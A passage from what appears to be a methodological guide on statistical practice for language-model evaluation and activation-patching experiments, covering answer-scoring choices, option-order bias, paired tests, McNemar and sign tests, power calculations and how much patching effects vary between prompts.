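Summing the token log-probabilities penalises long answers, because every extra token adds a negative number. Suppose a one-token answer has log-probability −2.0, and the tokens of a three-token answer have −1.0, −0.8 and −0.6. The sums are −2.0 and −2.4, so the short answer scores higher. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −2.0 and −0.8, which puts the long answer ahead. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses the average per token so that short, common strings such as "(0,0)" have no advantage.

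Other researchers divide by the number of characters, or subtract the log-probability that the answer has without the question. In the comparisons by Qian and colleagues, dividing by characters gave the better result only 55% of the time. Subtracting the answer's own log-probability separated 2-billion-parameter models from chance most clearly, but the scores rose least steadily during training, and the separation was among the worst in larger models. No correction was best throughout, and each one changes the quantity being estimated. A summed log-probability divided by length is no longer the log-probability of the answer, so a margin calculated from it can't be converted into odds.

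It is simpler to avoid the problem when writing the prompts. Izawa and colleagues gave all candidates the same format and number of tokens. In indirect object prompts, using only single-token names also keeps the candidates the same length.

Spelling variants can also split an answer's probability. If "True" has probability 0.20, "True" with a leading space has 0.30, and "False" with a leading space has 0.35, then comparing only the versions with a leading space selects "False", although "True" has 0.50 in total. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes fixing this by adding up the probabilities of five such variants before taking the logarithm.

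### Option order and wording

When the prompt lists lettered options, their order matters. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which the small model Phi-3-mini had to choose the type of energy a radiator gives off. Park and Lee rotated the four options so that "heat" appeared once under each letter. The model answered A every time, so it was right once and wrong three times. If they had tested only the usual order, which has "heat" under A, its answer would have looked like knowledge.

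They ran 41 models on 12 benchmarks in this way. On benchmarks with at least three options, accuracy differed by an average of 16.7 points depending on whether the right answer had the best or the worst letter, and 15.4% of model pairs changed rank with the rotation. Answers changed mostly on questions where the model's top two options were close in probability. Small models are especially sensitive. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations*, showed 1,200 questions to each of two Qwen3 models in eight orders. The 0.6-billion-parameter model changed its answer at least once on 77% of the questions, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 55%.

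If the right answer is always A, a preference for A raises every result, and adding prompts makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. If the right answer's position is random, the preference adds to the variation between prompts, which the standard error includes. Averaging the probabilities over several answer orders cancels much of the preference but requires one forward pass per order. Averaging over four orders raised the accuracy of the two Qwen3 models by 5.3 and 3.8 points.

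A more stable answer can still be wrong. Ok and colleagues combined each order with its reverse, which cut the 16.7 points to 8.2. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points.

Wording is harder to balance because it has no complete list of alternatives. *The Wording Effect* (2026) cites earlier work in which formatting alone changed accuracy by tens of points. *Flaw or Artifact* (2025) attributes much of this sensitivity to the scoring. It tested 7 models on 6 benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and results varied much less between templates when another language model judged the written answers than under log-probability scoring or strict text matching. This suggests that scoring a forced-choice experiment by log-probability itself adds variation that depends on the wording.

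The practical response is to use several wordings. Qian and colleagues found that a single wording won only 37% of its comparisons in the small models and 35% in the larger ones. An experiment with one wording supports a claim only about that wording. Comparing two conditions on the same prompts removes the problem only if the wording affects both conditions equally.

### Numerical precision

A deterministic score can still change slightly from one computer to another. Computers round when they add, so the last digits depend on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and with how many prompts are processed together (the batch size). Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, ran four models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, always taking the most probable next token. One reasoning model's accuracy on the 30 problems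 of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation across the combinations of 9.15 points in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero in the 32-bit format FP32. The two models without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points in BF16.

These figures come from written answers, in which one changed token can alter everything after it. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Forced-choice scoring fixes the text in advance, so a rounding error cannot spread this way. The error shifts the margin only slightly, so it can reverse a choice only when the candidates are almost tied. Running the same prompts on other hardware measures this error but does not measure how the model would do on other prompts.

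Storing a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory is a larger change. Khan and colleagues found that, with the simplest rounding method, 8-bit weights lowered the accuracy of their two models by 0.7 and 0.4 points. 4-bit weights lowered it by 14.3 and 5.6 points, so an experiment on a heavily compressed copy is testing a different model from the original.

### The scored choice and the written answer

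Forced-choice scoring measures which candidate a model prefers, but the model may write something else. The gap between GPT-2 small's two accuracies on the indirect object task is one example. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for such gaps. The model may begin with other words, as in "I believe the answer is A", so that the first token is not a candidate. Or the first token may look like a candidate but not be an answer, as when "A" begins an ordinary sentence.

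The gap between the two methods can be large, and either one can give the higher score. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) scored eight open models by both methods on RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 questions about computer security. Gemma-4 got 86.6% by log-probability and 45.7% in writing, while Qwen3.6 got 59.2% and 85.9%. The median gap was only 2.8 points, so the choice of method mattered little for most of the models, but you can't tell from a log-probability score alone which models are the exceptions.

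The two methods can also disagree on individual prompts even when their averages are similar. In *Agree to Disagree*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) converted three datasets about personal pronouns to test six models by both methods on the same items. The methods conflicted on 20.2% of the items. On one dataset, the correlation between their results was below 0.08 in 22 of 23 combinations of model and pronoun, so the scored choice barely predicted which sentences the model would get wrong in writing.

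This matters more for claims about behaviour than for claims about an internal preference, such as which name a head promotes. In either case, a researcher can report the total probability of the candidates before rescaling. In the two Qwen3 models, the four letters had 79% and 73% of the next-token probability on average. If two names share only 2%, the model would rarely write either of them, even with a margin of 3 between them.

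## Comparing two conditions on the same prompts

Most interpretability claims compare two conditions, such as a model with and without one attention head. If a researcher runs both conditions on the same prompts, they should calculate the difference on each prompt, then average the differences. Whatever makes a prompt easy or hard affects both conditions, so much of its effect cancels in the subtraction.

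The notebook's eight margins have a mean of 3.55 and a standard deviation of 1.37. If disabling a head lowered them by 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, their mean would fall to 3.05. A researcher who treated the two means as results from separate sets of prompts would get a standard error of 0.68 for the difference, so the drop of 0.5 would look like noise. But the eight differences have a standard deviation of only 0.08, because the effect of disabling the head hardly varies between prompts, even though the margins vary a great deal. The standard error of the mean difference is therefore only 0.03.

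### The paired standard error

If dᵢ is the difference between the two scores on prompt i, then

paired standard error = standard deviation of the dᵢ / √n

The variance of the differences depends on how strongly the two conditions vary together:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

An unpaired analysis leaves out the covariance term. When both conditions have the same variance and their scores have correlation r, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r. If r is negative, the unpaired formula underestimates the uncertainty, but this is rare because a prompt that is hard in one condition is usually hard in the other.

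Miller applies this to two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the earlier example, and have a correlation of 0.5. The unpaired variance is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The covariance is 1/24, so the paired variance is 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12, half the unpaired variance. Miller gives the paired variance as 1/9, a reduction of one third, but this is an arithmetic error. That reduction would require a correlation of 1/3.

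Calculating a paired standard error requires each model's results on individual questions, so two published averages are not enough. Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' accuracy on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions, but had to treat the models as independent because the results for individual questions were not public. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points) were not significant after a correction for all 36 possible comparisons. Chandrahas regards three as an upper limit on the number of non-significant gaps, because a paired test would probably have been more sensitive.

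### Correlation and noise in real evaluations

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the paired standard error for more than 100,000 pairs of models. (This is Sida Wang, not the Wang who led the indirect object study.) On most benchmarks it was close to the standard error of one model's accuracy, √(p(1 − p)/n). For two independent models of equal accuracy it would be √2 times as large, so the finding implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' results. As a rough guide for planning, if two models are each right 80% of the time, exactly one of them will be right on about 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, of the questions. The rule fails on multiple-choice tests when models are close to guessing, because their results are then nearly independent.

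*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a similar benefit in 40 comparisons between models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Unpaired comparisons would have needed 1.33 to 5.39 times as many questions as paired ones, with a median of 2.15.

Wang also separately measured Miller's two sources of variation, between questions and between answers to the same question. In comparisons between two models, the variation between answers was usually larger. Averaging several answers to each question therefore helps most when the researcher also pairs the questions. Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, show this for an assumed accuracy of about 50%.

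| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Forced-choice probabilities and margins give the advantage shown in the last row without the need for repeated answers. Wang's data are all right-or-wrong scores, mostly from pairs of different models. Two conditions of the same model may be much more alike, so it is better to calculate the standard error from the experiment's own differences than to use a typical one.

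### Prompts on which the conditions disagree

The change raised the model's score on twenty prompts from 14 right answers to 17. Suppose the model was right both before and after the change on 13 prompts, wrong both times on 2, right only after it on 4, and right only before it on 1.

The 15 prompts with the same result both times say nothing about which condition is better. The exact McNemar test therefore uses only the five disagreements. If the change made no difference to accuracy, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one under that assumption. Of the 32 possible sequences of five tosses, 12 give a split of 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 in either direction:

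p = 12/32 = 0.375

By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. A gain of 15 points on 20 prompts is far from significant. With 200 prompts and the same proportions, the score rises from 140 to 170, the disagreements split 40 to 10, and p is 0.00002. The ordinary 95% interval for the gain, which was −6 to 36 points with 20 prompts, narrows to 8 to 22 points. Sixty prompts in the same proportions would have been enough for significance, since a split of 12 to 3 gives p = 0.035.

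In this example, the totals alone rule out a significant result. A rise from 14 to 17 can come from disagreements of 3 to 0 (p = 0.25), 4 to 1 (p = 0.375), 5 to 2 (p = 0.45) or 6 to 3 (p = 0.51).

Prompts on which the two conditions agree affect the size of the effect but not the p-value. If the conditions disagree on five prompts, split 4 to 1, the p-value is the same with 20 prompts as with 2,000, but the accuracy gain is 15 percentage points with 20 prompts and 0.15 with 2,000. A paper should therefore report all four counts (both right, both wrong, only the first right, only the second right).

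Many papers use an approximate version of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which compares two scoring methods on the same sentence pairs, gives it as

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the two kinds of disagreement. For 4 and 1 this gives p = 0.37, close to the exact value, but some versions leave out the "− 1", and then p is 0.18. Chandrahas's library uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

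The choice of test can matter in large samples too. Kotawala compared Gemma-7B with Llama-3-8B on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense text completion. The disagreements split 295 to 249, and the approximate test without the correction gives p = 0.049, while the exact test gives p = 0.054. These two p-values represent nearly the same strength of evidence, so a conclusion that depends on which version of the test is used is weak.

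### The smallest possible p-value

The sign test applies the same coin-toss calculation to continuous scores, such as changes in the margin. It counts how many differences are positive and how many are negative. The most extreme result is that all n differences have the same sign, and the two-sided p-value is then

p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

| Pairs, all with the same sign | Two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
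| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

An experiment with five prompt pairs can't reach p < 0.05, however large and consistent the effect is, and one with six pairs can do so only if all six differences are in the same direction. For right-or-wrong scores, n is the number of prompts on which one condition is right and the other wrong, so an experiment on 100 prompts with only five such disagreements can't give a significant result either. A researcher who tests many components needs a stricter threshold, and so more pairs.

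The sign-flip test, which Chandrahas's library also offers, uses the sizes of the differences. It goes through every possible combination of signs for the differences and counts how often their average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. With five pairs, there are 32 combinations. If all the differences are positive, only the all-positive and all-negative combinations give an average that far from zero, so p is 2/32, the same minimum as before.

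The paired t-test can give a much lower p-value than the sign test. It divides the average difference by its standard error and compares the result with the t-distribution. For differences of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the average is 14 standard errors from zero and p is about 0.00015, compared with 0.063 for the sign test. The t-test's p-value is lower because it assumes the differences follow a normal distribution, under which five such similar values would be very unlikely if the true average were zero.

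Five values are too few to check that assumption. Suppose a patch raises the margin by about 1 on 90% of prompt pairs and lowers it by 9 on the other 10%, so that its average effect is zero. The chance that five random pairs include none from that 10% is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In all those samples the t-test would give strong evidence for a positive average. The sign test would not reach significance with five pairs. With more pairs it would correctly show that the effect is usually positive, but this does not imply that the average is positive.

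An outlier can also keep the t-test from detecting an effect, because it inflates the standard error. If the last of the five differences were 6.2 instead of 1.2, the t-test's p-value would rise to 0.13, while the sign test's would still be 0.063. But when the differences are close to normal, the t-test needs fewer prompts, for the same reason given earlier for averaging margins instead of counting their signs.

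For right-or-wrong scores, the ordinary paired interval is unreliable in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues repeated their coverage simulations with pairs of models whose results are correlated. The ordinary and bootstrap intervals again did badly in small samples, while a Bayesian interval that models the correlation came close to its stated coverage. The ordinary interval also has zero width whenever the two conditions agree on every prompt, although two conditions that agree on all 20 sampled prompts could still disagree on up to 14% of the prompt population.

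### Sample size and minimum detectable effect

The number of prompts needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and on the variance s² of the differences between conditions. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level with 80% power,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ² ≈ 7.85 × s² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. Solving for δ gives the minimum detectable effect of an experiment whose size is already fixed:

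δ = 2.80 × s / √n

Miller's example uses a variance of 1/9 and a difference of 3 percentage points, so n = 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03² = 969 questions. A correlation of 0.5 actually implies a variance of 1/12, which reduces the requirement to 727. When models sample their answers, the variance s² also includes the sampling noise. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

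For right-or-wrong scores, the variance follows from the disagreement rate d, the share of prompts on which exactly one condition is right. Each difference is 1, −1 or 0, so the average squared difference is d, and subtracting the square of the mean leaves s² = d − δ². The formula then gives these numbers of prompts:

| Disagreement rate | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 20-point difference |
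|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 307 | 71 | impossible |
| 20% | 621 | 150 | 32 |
| 30% | 935 | 228 | 52 |
| 40% | 1,248 | 307 | 71 |

One cell is impossible because the difference can't exceed the disagreement rate. The smallest numbers are somewhat too low because the formula uses a normal approximation. For example, when the disagreement rate is 20% and the difference is 20 points, every disagreement favours the same condition, and the exact test needs 39 prompts rather than the 32 given by the formula.

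Twenty prompts are too few for almost any comparison of this kind. Even if the two conditions disagree on 25% of the prompt population and every disagreement favours the same condition, an experiment with 20 prompts has only 38% power, because it will often include fewer than the six disagreements needed for significance.

A low disagreement rate makes small differences easier to detect. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, two versions of a model called calme differed by 1.18 points and disagreed on 3% of the questions. By Kotawala's calculation, detecting that gap takes 1,697 questions. Two unrelated models, Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, differed by 1.88 points but disagreed on 26% of the questions, so detecting their larger gap takes 5,787 questions. An intervention that changes few answers, nearly all in one direction, is closer to the calme case.

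In small benchmarks too, the smallest detectable difference grows with the number of prompts on which the two conditions disagree. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect limits on their authority, has 45 paired scenarios. The smallest difference it can detect is about 18.5 points when the conditions disagree on 10 scenarios and 42.4 points when they disagree on all 45. *PolyRoute* (2026) calculates that its 322 test items can separate its five best systems at the stricter 0.01 level only if they differ by at least 3.6 points, but the largest gap between them is 2.8 points.

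Before the experiment, the disagreement rate has to be estimated, for example from a pilot run or Wang's rule. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) recommends calculating power for a range of plausible values. It advises against calculating power afterwards from the observed effect, since that only restates the p-value.

Kotawala describes a natural shortcut that gives about half the correct number of prompts with three common software tools. The researcher takes the number of prompts per condition from a calculator for unpaired data and multiplies it by 1 − r. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of r = 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 prompts instead of the correct 1,028.

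### Why significant results from small experiments exaggerate

On 20 prompts, the smallest gain that can be significant is 30 points, which requires a change to fix six prompts and break none. Suppose a change truly improves accuracy by 10 points, fixing 15% of prompts and breaking 5%. With 20 prompts, the measured improvement would be significant about 3% of the time, and it would then be at least three times the true gain.

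The same happens with continuous scores. In the earlier example, a head raises the margin by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 between pairs. The table assumes normally distributed estimates and a known standard deviation.

| Prompt pairs | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average size of significant estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 0.97 | 1.23 |
| 30 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
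| 62 | 80% | 0.35 | 0.56 |

The average estimate over all experiments with eight pairs is still 0.5. The exaggeration appears when researchers publish or follow up only the significant results, because an estimate from eight pairs has to be almost twice the true effect to count as significant. Anyone who plans a follow-up study around an effect of 1.23 will use far too few pairs.

Card and colleagues used simulation to estimate how much significant results exaggerate the true difference. They assumed a test with 500 items, a true difference of 2 points and disagreement on 10% of items, drew many random datasets and applied McNemar's test to each. The power was about 25%, and the significant results overstated the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power was nearly 80% and the factor was 1.1.

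At very low power, a significant result can even have the wrong sign. *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) reports a simulation with 9% power in which significant estimates were about five times too large and 6% of them had the wrong sign. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a case by the statisticians Gelman and Carlin with 6% power, in which significant estimates were 9.7 times too large and 24% had the wrong sign.

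Small samples can give unstable results on real benchmarks. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, compared ways of choosing which frames of a long video a model sees, first on 200 questions and then on all 900. Three of the four differences were larger on the 200 questions, by a factor of up to 3.8 (6.5 points versus 1.7), and the fourth changed sign. Lin had also used the 200 questions during development, which may explain part of the drop. But chance alone can reverse an effect. In 35.8% of 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions, the effect had the opposite sign from the one on the full benchmark.

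### A non-significant difference is not equality

The p-value of 0.375 for 14 against 17 right answers does not show that the change had no effect. The interval from −6 to 36 points includes zero, but also a gain of 30 points. A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect that matters. *Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a plan for testing the fairness of language models, therefore requires every finding of "no evidence" to be reported with the smallest effect the design could have detected. For 30 prompt pairs with nine disagreements, it calculates that the true split among disagreements would have to be about 91 to 9 to be detectable, a difference of 25 points over all 30 pairs. For 50 pairs with 15 disagreements, the split would have to be 84 to 16, a difference of 20 points.

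A researcher can use an equivalence test to claim that two conditions are practically equal. They decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, such as anything within 5 points, and claim equivalence only if the whole 90% interval lies inside that range. Using a 90% interval gives each limit a 5% risk of error. On all 900 questions, Lin's own method of choosing frames beat evenly spaced frames by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 4.1. This supports equivalence within 5 points, but not within 2.

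Showing that two conditions are equivalent takes at least as many prompts as detecting a difference between them. If two conditions are equally accurate and disagree on 20% of prompts, you need about 690 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that their accuracies are within 5 points of each other, compared with 621 for the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

Researchers often make the same mistake when they compare two components. Suppose patching one head raises the margin by 0.6 and patching another raises it by 0.4, each with a standard error of 0.25. Only the first effect is significant, but this doesn't show that the first head matters more. To test that, researchers need to calculate the difference between the two patching effects for each prompt pair, then test whether the mean difference of 0.2 is significant.

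## How much a patching effect varies between prompts

One argument for not using statistics in patching experiments is that the model is deterministic, so the patching effect on a prompt pair is exact and there is no error to estimate.

This is true of the pair, but measuring the patching effect on one pair, however precisely, doesn't tell us the average effect across the task.

### Exact effects and general claims

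Even on a single pair of prompts, the effect is exact only if nothing in the intervention is random. Swapping one name for another gives the same effect every time, apart from rounding. Some researchers instead make the corrupted run by adding random noise to the key words' input embeddings, so the effect on the same prompt changes each time the noise is redrawn. In the version that Zhang and Nanda tested, the noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.

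Mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a set of reference prompts, also introduces chance variation. Joseph Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) (not the Miller who wrote on error bars) used it in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* to test the published indirect object circuit, a small subset of a model's components and connections that is said to carry out a task. They ablated everything outside the circuit and measured what share of the full model's margin remained. The share rose steadily as they enlarged the reference set, so the number of reference prompts changes the intervention itself.

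Even if every effect is measured exactly, one prompt pair is enough for a claim about a task only if the effect is the same on all pairs. The argument against statistics therefore depends on an unstated assumption that effects hardly vary, which experiments can test.

Some claims need only one pair of prompts. If disabling a head lowers the margin on one prompt, that run proves the head can affect this behaviour. Likewise, a single exception refutes the claim that a head always helps. But a claim that a head "typically" restores the answer, or restores half of it "on average", needs a sample.

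### Edge scores in GPT-2 small

Méloux and colleagues measured how much effects vary for the edges of a model, which are the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. For each edge and each prompt pair, they intervened on that edge alone and recorded the change in the output score. They then calculated the edge's coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of its effect across pairs divided by the absolute value of the average:

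CV = σ / |μ|

The standard deviation was often close to half the average, a CV of about 0.5. If effects with this CV follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie between zero and twice the average, so one randomly chosen pair could make an edge look unimportant or twice as important as it is.

Méloux and colleagues ran the exact computation only on GPT-2 small, because it took too much compute for larger models. It covered indirect object identification and Greater-Than, a task in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year. They don't report how many prompts they used, so it is hard to say how precise the CVs are. A CV near 0.5 is a reasonable starting point for planning, but it may not apply to other models or to whole heads.

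They also tested edge attribution patching, a fast approximation. It multiplies the change in an activation between the two prompts by the gradient, which measures how quickly the output score responds to a small change in that activation. This scores all edges in two forward passes and one backward pass, instead of requiring a separate run for each edge. The approximate scores often had a CV above 1. At a CV of 1, again assuming a normal distribution, 16% of pairs would give an effect with the wrong sign.

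The CV was higher for the approximate scores than for the exact ones because the approximation reduced the averages by a larger proportion than it reduced the standard deviations. Using more prompts makes the average approximate score less noisy, but doesn't correct it if it is too low.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the signal for any given edge is weak, often weaker than the noise, and the circuits they built from such scores changed from sample to sample. But that comparison is for a single pair. Averaging over n pairs improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √n, so with a CV of 1 and 100 independent pairs, the average is ten standard errors from zero. The variation is therefore no reason to abandon patching if the experiment uses enough prompts.

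The CV for an edge or a head also depends on the population of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a narrow set of prompts for exploring what a component does, and a wide one for confirming a hypothesis about a circuit. A CV from the narrow set will usually be too low for planning the wider experiment.

On a fixed prompt, an effect can depend on what the other heads are doing. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) tested this for two connected heads in GPT-2 small. One copies the right name to the output, and an earlier one helps it avoid the wrong name. With the copying head's output held fixed, changing the earlier head altered the copying head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. A replication on 24 new prompts, with criteria set in advance, succeeded in all eight templates. This stability matters to anyone who adds up effects measured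 one head at a time, but it isn't evidence of how much the effect differs between prompts.

### From the CV to a number of pairs

The 95% interval for an average effect extends 1.96 × σ/√n to either side. To make that distance a fraction r of the average, set it equal to r × |μ| and solve for n:

n = (1.96 × CV / r)²

The table gives the number of independent pairs for three levels of precision.

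| CV | Within 50% of the average | Within 20% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 24 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 96 | 384 |
| 2 | 61 | 384 | 1,537 |
| 2.8 | 120 | 753 | 3,012 |

An effect with a CV of 0.5 needs about 24 pairs for a relative error of 20% and 96 for 10%. With a CV of 1, the numbers are 96 and 384. Doubling the CV or halving the error multiplies the number of pairs by four. The last row is for the head in the earlier power example, which raised the margin by 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1.4.

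The smallest entries are too low. Using the t-distribution raises 4 pairs to 7 and 24 to 27. The correction hardly matters from about 100 pairs on.

Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts, enough to estimate an effect with a CV of 1 to within about 9%. They count a head as detected if its average effect lies at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. That standard deviation is taken across heads rather than prompts, so a head can pass the test by a wide margin even if its effect varies greatly between prompts.

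A researcher has to estimate the CV from a pilot run, and a small pilot gives a poor estimate. With eight pairs and normally distributed effects, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from two thirds of the measured one to twice as large. Since n grows with the square of the CV, the experiment could need less than half the calculated number of pairs or four times as many. A pilot of 30 pairs narrows this range to between 0.6 and 1.8 times the calculated number. The average effect in the CV's denominator is also uncertain, and if it is close to zero, the estimated CV is unreliable.

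Some patching effects vary little enough between prompts that a modest sample can measure them. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports patching experiments with 100 pairs per setting and compares them with an earlier version that used 50. The effect was the probability of the answer the patch should produce minus the probability of the original answer, on a scale from −1 to 1, measured at the layer where this difference was largest. The median change between the two versions was 0.010. Of 119 tests for a difference between them, 5 gave p < 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce. A median change this small suggests that the standard deviation between pairs was roughly 0.1.

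That experiment kept only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. This filter is common and often sensible, but effects may be quite different on the prompts it removes, so the result applies only to prompts the model answers correctly.

### Three claims and what they cost

The number of pairs also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. The cheapest claim is that the average effect is not zero. Putting the average effect itself into the earlier power formula gives

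n = 7.85 × CV²

for an 80% chance of detecting it. With a CV of 1, that is 8 pairs.

It takes more pairs to claim that the effect has a particular size, for example that a head restores half of the margin rather than a third or two thirds. With a CV of 1, it takes 96 pairs to estimate the effect to within 20%, as calculated in the table above.

A ranking usually costs more again. Suppose one head has an average effect μ and another has 0.8 × μ, with the same standard deviation σ. If their effects on the same pairs have correlation ρ, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the number of pairs is

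n = 7.85 × 2(1 − ρ) × CV² / 0.2²

where the CV is that of the larger effect.

| CV | The effect is not zero | Its size, within 20% | Larger than an effect 20% smaller (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 24 | 98 |
| 1 | 8 | 96 | 392 |
| 2 | 31 | 384 | 1,570 |

For the first cell the formula gives only 2 pairs, but the sign test cannot reach significance with fewer than six. (The other two numbers in that column are slightly low. A t-test would need 10 and 34.)

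Ranking two heads takes fewer pairs if both tend to matter on the same prompts. A correlation of 0.5 between their effects halves the numbers in the last column. If one head has a large effect on prompts where the other has little, the correlation is negative, and at −0.5 the numbers rise by half. An experiment with 20 pairs can often show that two heads both matter, but it usually can't show which matters more unless the difference between their effects is large.

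### When the clean and corrupted scores are close

Normalised recovery adds variation when the model barely distinguishes the two prompts in a pair, so that the clean and corrupted margins are nearly equal. Even a small change in the margin is then many times larger than the gap between them.

Here are five invented pairs. The middle column is the patched margin minus the corrupted one.

| Pair | Gap | Change from the patch | Recovery |
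|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.00 |

On the first four pairs, the patch restores about half of the gap. On the fifth, it has the smallest effect in logits but by far the largest recovery, because the gap is only 0.1. If the gap were −0.1, a trivial difference in the model's output, the recovery would be −9. The next table shows how this pair affects four summaries of the same data.

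| Summary | Fifth gap = 0.1 | Fifth gap = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five ratios | 2.20 | −1.40 |
| Ratio of the means | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mean after clipping to 0–1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Median ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The mean of the ratios is useless here because a single pair determines its sign. The ratio of the means divides the average change by the average gap, so the fifth pair adds almost nothing to the denominator and only its 0.9 logits to the numerator.

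Clipping limits the fifth pair's effect, but that pair still moves the result by 0.2. Clipping also introduces a bias. If a head's recovery is 0.5 on half of the pairs and −0.5 on the rest, its true average is zero, but clipping the negative values to zero raises the average to 0.25. Asiaee's guarantees apply to the clipped average, which may not be the quantity a reader has in mind.

The median is stable, but it describes a typical pair and ignores how large the effects on the others are.

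For the ratio of the means, the standard deviation of the five ratios gives the wrong standard error. The correct one starts from how far each pair departs from the overall ratio R:

eᵢ = changeᵢ − R × gapᵢ

standard error ≈ standard deviation of the eᵢ / (√n × average gap)

For the five pairs this gives 0.05, compared with 1.70 for the mean of the ratios. You can estimate the same quantity without the formula by bootstrapping over whole pairs and recalculating both averages in every resample. With only five pairs, both methods give rough estimates.

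The choice also affects results on real data. The published figure for the indirect object circuit, 87% of the full model's margin, is a ratio of means. Miller and colleagues instead calculated the percentage for each prompt and averaged those percentages, which gave substantially higher values. Their denominator, the full model's margin, can be close to zero, just as the gap between two prompts can.

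Some researchers drop pairs with a small gap, which is legitimate if they set the threshold before looking at the patching effects and report how many pairs they dropped. Their conclusions then apply only to pairs where the model's output clearly differs between the two prompts. Requiring the model to answer both prompts correctly doesn't ensure a large gap, because it can do so with margins of 0.05 and −0.05, which are only 0.1 apart.

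### Extreme values on single prompts

Miller and colleagues found several prompts on which the indirect object circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the full model's margin. They took this as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and suggested that very high and very low values may partly balance out.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, offer a less worrying explanation for the extremes. They compared how much the output score changes between the corrupted and the clean prompt in the circuit and in the full model:

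unfaithfulness = |1 − (change in the circuit / change in the full model)|

A perfect circuit scores 0. Scores varied widely between prompts even when researchers found a separate circuit for each prompt, all of about the same size. The variation therefore can't be explained by a circuit built from averages suiting some prompts better than others. In one template for subject-verb agreement, most prompts scored close to 0, but one scored about 20.

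On that prompt, a circuit with only 31 edges scored 0.267, but the score rose to around 80 for larger circuits. A circuit that includes more of the model should not be hundreds of times worse at imitating it, which suggests something is wrong with the score.

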